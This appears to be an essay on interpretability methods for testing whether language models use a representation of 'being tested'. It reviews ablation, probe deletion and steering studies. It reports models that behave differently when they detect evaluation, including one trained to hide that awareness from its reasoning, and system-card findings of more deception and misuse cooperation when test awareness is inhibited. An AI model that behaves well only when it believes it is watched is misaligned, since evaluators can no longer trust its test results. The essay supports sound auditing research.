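The argument should also include the reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for them. Each record contains the rationale for the doubt, its assumptions and its possible impact, and anyone who dismisses the doubt has to explain why. An obvious defeater for a claim of non-use is that another component could have compensated during the test. Removing the main components first would partly address this, and the record could list which combinations remain untested.

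Lin and Liu similarly ask researchers to list in their papers the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains the required evidence. Such checks could catch a missing test, but they can't establish that a test was good enough.

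An independent analyst should also be able to reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a statement about a circuit only if a large majority of reasonable settings produce it, with thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. In the GPT-2 study, the most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of results. Agreement alone would not establish non-use, because every analyst might remove one component at a time and miss the same backup.

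This weakness also affects Seth and Sankarapu's proposed remedy for dangerous properties, which is to add evidence from inside the model. Overall, they rate ablation above behavioral tests, circuits and probes for covering the failures of AI agents. But unless the tests include conditions in which a dangerous feature would have to act, ablation cannot support a claim that the feature plays no part.

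## Tests that remove a safety-relevant feature from a model

An ablation can show that a model doesn't use something only if it removes that thing. A component is easy to remove, since an attention head passes nothing on once an experimenter sets its output to zero. In this section, a feature is a concept represented inside the model, such as "this conversation is a test". Features are much harder to remove, because the model may spread a concept over hundreds of activation values and may store it more than once.

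### Deleting a direction leaves the information in place

Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read the concept from a layer's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction, w, and an experimenter can delete everything the activations h contain along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

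Here w has length 1. If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). If the model then fails at its task, researchers commonly conclude that it needed the removed information, and if its performance barely changes, they conclude that it did not.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trains a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the information is gone. The experiments used small networks of five designs, each with four layers and 128 activations per position. Each network learned to track one of three things: whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones (parity), how deeply its brackets are nested, or the result of a series of reorderings of three objects.

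The new probes did as well as the old ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score stayed at 1.000 for a transformer trained on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a Mamba network trained on parity. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new score was within 0.02 of the original.

Jiang explains this with a network that stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y). The first probe happens to read the first copy, so the experimenter deletes it, leaving (0, y). A new probe can still read y from the second copy. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, performance collapses even though y is still there. If it uses the second, performance stays the same even though the network needs y. Neither result shows whether the network could work without y.

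I still think the collapse is evidence of use. Jiang also deleted random directions along which the activations vary about as much, and this reduced performance by at most 0.4%, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction. A collapse shows that the network depends on that encoding of y. Unchanged performance is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use y, because the experimenter may have deleted a copy that the network doesn't use.

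#### Deleting every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough method. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. In the example above, the second round would find and delete the second copy. The experimenter then removes all these directions from the running network and measures its performance.

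Deleting dozens of directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random ones. The losses below are shares of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs:

| Network and task | Directions deleted | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
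| Mamba, parity | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, reorderings | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Transformer, brackets | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Transformer, brackets | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and reorderings, so anyone relying on that test would have concluded that these networks hardly used the information. The random control matters because deleting any hundred directions from a layer with only 128 activations is destructive, as the last row shows.

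The method also detects a kind of redundancy that ablating individual heads misses. In the bracket transformer, the four heads of the first layer have nearly the same function, so no single head is necessary. But all four write to the same stream of activations, so deleting the right directions from that stream removes what they all contributed.

#### When the probes find nothing more

Features are harder to remove completely from larger networks. Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters and 768 activations per position, deleting up to 256 directions. On parity, the models lost 89% and 71% of their performance, compared with 1% and 2% for random directions. But probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across the two tasks, so complete removal would reduce performance by at least this much.

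In the 130-million-parameter model, the first probe's direction carried no more variation than a random direction, and deleting it reduced performance on parity by 0.02%. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, because the deletion hardly changed the activations.

Even complete removal eliminates only the information a linear probe can read. Suppose a network stores y as two random bits, a and b, with y = a XOR b. Neither bit alone reveals anything about y, and no linear probe can recover y from them, but a later layer could. Jiang cites earlier work in which erasing a concept to block one type of nonlinear probe did not stop another type from recovering it.

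This may have happened in one of the small Mamba networks trained on parity. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network solved the task as well as before. It was the only complete removal among the small networks that did not reduce performance. The deletion was in the last of four layers, where little computation remained to work out the answer again, so some of the information presumably survived in a form the probe could not read. An auditor who saw only the probe score and the unchanged performance would have had what looked like clear evidence that the network did not use the information.

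Claims that a model does not use a feature range from "omitted" to "irrelevant throughout". If deleting one direction has no effect, this shows only that the direction is dispensable on the inputs tested. If removing all linear encodings of the feature at that layer has no effect, the same claim holds for all of them. Neither result shows that the feature itself is irrelevant.

### A head can matter without carrying the concept

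Finding a component that matters does not settle what it does either. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters through four tests:

- Does removing the head damage the behavior?
- Can a probe read the task from the head's activation?
- Does restoring the activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
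- Does moving the activation to a different prompt carry the task with it?

Quirke's clearest case is a group of five heads that Qwen, one of the three models, needs for adding and subtracting times. Removing them divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5 on these questions and by at most 1.6 on other kinds. Probes could identify the task from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. It would be natural to call this head part of the model's representation of "add".

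Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the probability of the addition prompt's answer rose 3.4-fold. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the probability of the first prompt's answer rose 3.8-fold. The head had carried over something about the first prompt, but not the operation. None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

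If suppressing a feature that an auditor has labeled "being tested" changes the model's behavior, the model used some information the feature carries, but that information may have been the tone of the prompt or the presence of a harmful request. The control is to suppress a different feature, or a random one, by the same amount.

Quirke checked the negative results by trying the method where it should succeed. Inserting a known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. So the method can detect a transferable state when the task is open, but it is unknown whether it can when the prompt asks for the opposite task, as in the head experiments. The target prompt's own instruction also remained available to all the other heads, whose combined effect could have outweighed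 that of the changed head.

Quirke reported a related null result with an upper bound. The experiment added a direction for "plus" or "minus" to Qwen while it worked on longer sums. In 32 trials each way, the model never gave the answer for the inserted operation, so the true rate is below 10.9% with 95% confidence. The experiment first had to pass several checks, including one that the intervention measurably changed the output. In one of the two cases it barely did, so that half of the result deserves less weight.

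### The representation of being tested

Safety researchers are particularly interested in a model's representation that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when this feature is active, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Auditors would like to suppress the feature during a test and find that the model behaves just as well.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe a common way to find evaluation awareness in a model. They took 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations at the end of the paired prompts to get a direction. At the best layer in each of six open models, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users'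 messages with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

They then steered four of the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model wrote. Steering towards "test" made the models say more often that they were being tested. Steering away from it did not consistently make them say so less often, but at least 93.9% of each model's normal answers contained no such statement, so the rate had little room to fall. This null result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the models use the direction.

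#### Steering shifts a representation without erasing it

Unlike deletion, steering preserves the difference between prompts, which matters for claims that a model does not use a feature. Suppose the relevant activations are (5, 1) on a test prompt and (2, 1) in an ordinary conversation. Subtracting 3 from the first number gives (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Later layers now receive the activations from the test prompt that they used to receive from the ordinary conversation, which is the aim. But the two are still 3 apart, so a new probe at that layer would separate them as well as before. The ordinary conversation has also moved to a value that the model may never produce by itself. As in Ahmad and colleagues' account of ablation, the effect of the intervention depends on the starting activations.

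Steering can still give strong evidence that a model uses a feature. Tim Hua and colleagues showed this at ICLR 2026 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code in situations it classifies as tests, and leaves them out in deployment. The model classifies any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. De la Fuente adds, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, that further training made the model keep its test behavior even when the user told it that it was deployed. Steering towards deployment still overrode the company cue and reduced the test behavior.

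This result rules out even the weak claim that this model can do without the representation, at least for type hints. If the model had a second representation of being tested, it did not make up for the change. The researchers had planted the behavior, so they knew there was something to find.

#### A model that marks its answers

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model of their own, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to print the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judges that it is being tested, and to keep any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The sign gives researchers a label for test awareness that the model does not put into words. They tried to suppress it in three ways, by steering with the direction from the 16 pairs and by adding one of two statements to the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers with the sign on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and on HarmBench,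 a set of harmful requests:

| Condition | MMLU | TruthfulQA | BBH | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 99.7% | 99.9% | 63.2% | 5.0% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 0.2% |
| Told that it is deployed | 98.3% | 97.9% | 61.0% | 3.3% |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

In the last row, one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminates the sign on MMLU, so steering must have left most of the relevant signal intact. From the steering result alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the sign hardly depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested. The sentence in the prompt may have acted partly through the rule the model had learned, "print § if this is an evaluation", without changing what the model concluded from the question itself. Even so, the sign clearly depends on more than the format of the questions.

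Donnelly and colleagues also limited the steering to a strength that would not harm the model's performance, and stronger steering might have suppressed more of the signs. On HarmBench, the same strength removed nearly all of them, though there were few to remove. The result on one benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the steering works on the others.

#### Test awareness that nobody can read reliably

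An auditor who wants to confirm that test awareness is gone needs a probe that could detect it before the removal. Donnelly and colleagues tested how well three kinds of tool, all built without knowledge of what the sign means, could predict which answers would contain it. The best linear probe reached a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations reached 0.632. These are the best results from many settings, and on one of the four benchmarks all three tools were close to chance.

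The direction from the 16 pairs had a median AUC of 0.485 at the same position, no better than guessing, although it was the most effective direction for steering. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary models, where scores along the direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test. So if a probe along this direction detects nothing after suppression, that isn't evidence that the model has lost the information, because the probe may have detected nothing useful before suppression either.

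What models say is an equally poor guide. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. They also cite experiments in which adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. These experiments test whether the model uses the remark. They don't show whether it uses its awareness of being tested, because deleting a remark leaves the underlying representation in place.

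*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios designed to tempt an AI agent into harmful acts, most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting looked. Researchers can therefore also vary test awareness by changing the task, without first finding the model's representation of it.

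### Inhibiting test awareness in Claude

Anthropic has run suppression tests on its own models and describes them in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's February 2026 card, which reports "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehavior when researchers inhibited the model's representations of being tested.

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the researchers steered against several directions, including those for test awareness and sensitivity to monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's card, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Steering of this kind increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In June, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Sonnet 5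 that test awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects", but that the trend deserved close attention.

The increases are evidence of use, since they suggest that the models behaved a little better in these tests because they recognized them as tests. Steering could also have weakened the models' caution in some other way. The limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation support only the second step of the ladder, because they suggest that the models don't need the inhibited directions for that behavior in those scenarios. Steering leaves the information in the model, so a second representation of being tested could have kept the behavior the same.

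To see how much that leaves open, suppose a model has two representations of being tested, T₁ and T₂, and may also have good values, V, that hold whether or not anyone is watching. Three such models all behave well in a test:

| Model behaves well if | Inhibit T₁ | Inhibit T₁ and T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ or T₂ | Still behaves well | Misbehaves |
| V | Still behaves well | Still behaves well |
| T₁ or T₂ or V | Still behaves well | Still behaves well |

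Inhibiting T₁ alone gives the same reassuring result for all three models, although the first would misbehave in deployment. Inhibiting both representations reveals the first model's misbehavior. It doesn't distinguish the second model from the third, in which test awareness may well have contributed to the behavior, but this matters less for safety because both would behave well unobserved.

Anthropic's phrase "only modest behavioral effects" reasonably summarizes a series of small effects, and it does not imply that the models don't use the feature. But if the suppression was incomplete, the measured effects may understate the real ones, as they did with Jiang's partial deletions. Effects can also differ between models, so a modest effect in one model is weak evidence about another. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models towards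 and away from test awareness, and the effects on safety-related behavior varied in both size and direction.

The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the newest card, from November, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it out of 10 for test awareness. By the card's definition, a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

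That claim is about *contribution*, whereas inhibition tests *dependence*. If the model would usually have made the same choice for another reason, test awareness could shape a choice in 43% of transcripts even though inhibiting it changed few outcomes. The two measurements should be considered together, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

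### What would make a null result informative

When a feature is suppressed, a change in behavior deserves more weight as evidence than no change. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model uses a feature. Suppose also that if the model uses it, suppression changes the behavior only 40% of the time, because backups compensate or the removal is incomplete. If the model doesn't use it, suppression still changes the behavior 5% of the time, through accidental damage. An auditor who sees a change should then be 89% confident that the model uses the feature, while one who sees no change should still think there is a 39% chance that it does.

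If a better test would detect use 90% of the time, a null result brings the chance that the model uses the feature down to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a null result can't count for much until an auditor establishes that the test would probably have found an effect if there was one.

The first step is to check that the information is gone by training new probes after the removal, including nonlinear ones, and reporting how well they perform. The probes have to work before the removal, which is currently a serious obstacle for unstated test awareness. The check should also cover later layers, because a model that has lost the conclusion "this is a test" at one layer can often infer it again from clues in the prompt, which later attention heads can still read.

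For the same reason, the experimenter should remove all known representations of the feature together, at several layers, and compare the result with that of an equally large random removal.

Auditors also need scenarios in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. Without that incentive, a test can't show whether test awareness restrains the model, as with the agent that had no shortcut to take. The differences between MMLU and HarmBench suggest that auditors should also vary the kind of task and how obvious the test is.

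Finally, the test needs a positive control, a model known to use the feature and on which the same suppression should work. The models that Hua and Donnelly and their colleagues trained can serve as controls. In Donnelly's model, steering left the sign on 90.6% of MMLU answers even though the sign depends on test awareness. An auditor who steered another model the same way on similar questions and saw no change would therefore learn very little.

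A positive control also has to resemble the case it stands for. Donnelly's model rarely prints the sign in agent tasks, even when told it is being tested, so it can't show whether suppression works in those tasks. Similarly, Quirke's task vector worked on open prompts but failed against an explicit instruction. A planted habit such as adding type hints may also be easier to suppress than a disposition that developed throughout a model's training.

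A null result that met all these conditions would support a claim such as "When none of the probes we tried could detect test awareness, misbehavior in these 500 scenarios rose by less than one percentage point." This would still show only that the feature is dispensable in the scenarios tested, but the claim would cover every representation of the feature that the auditor could find.
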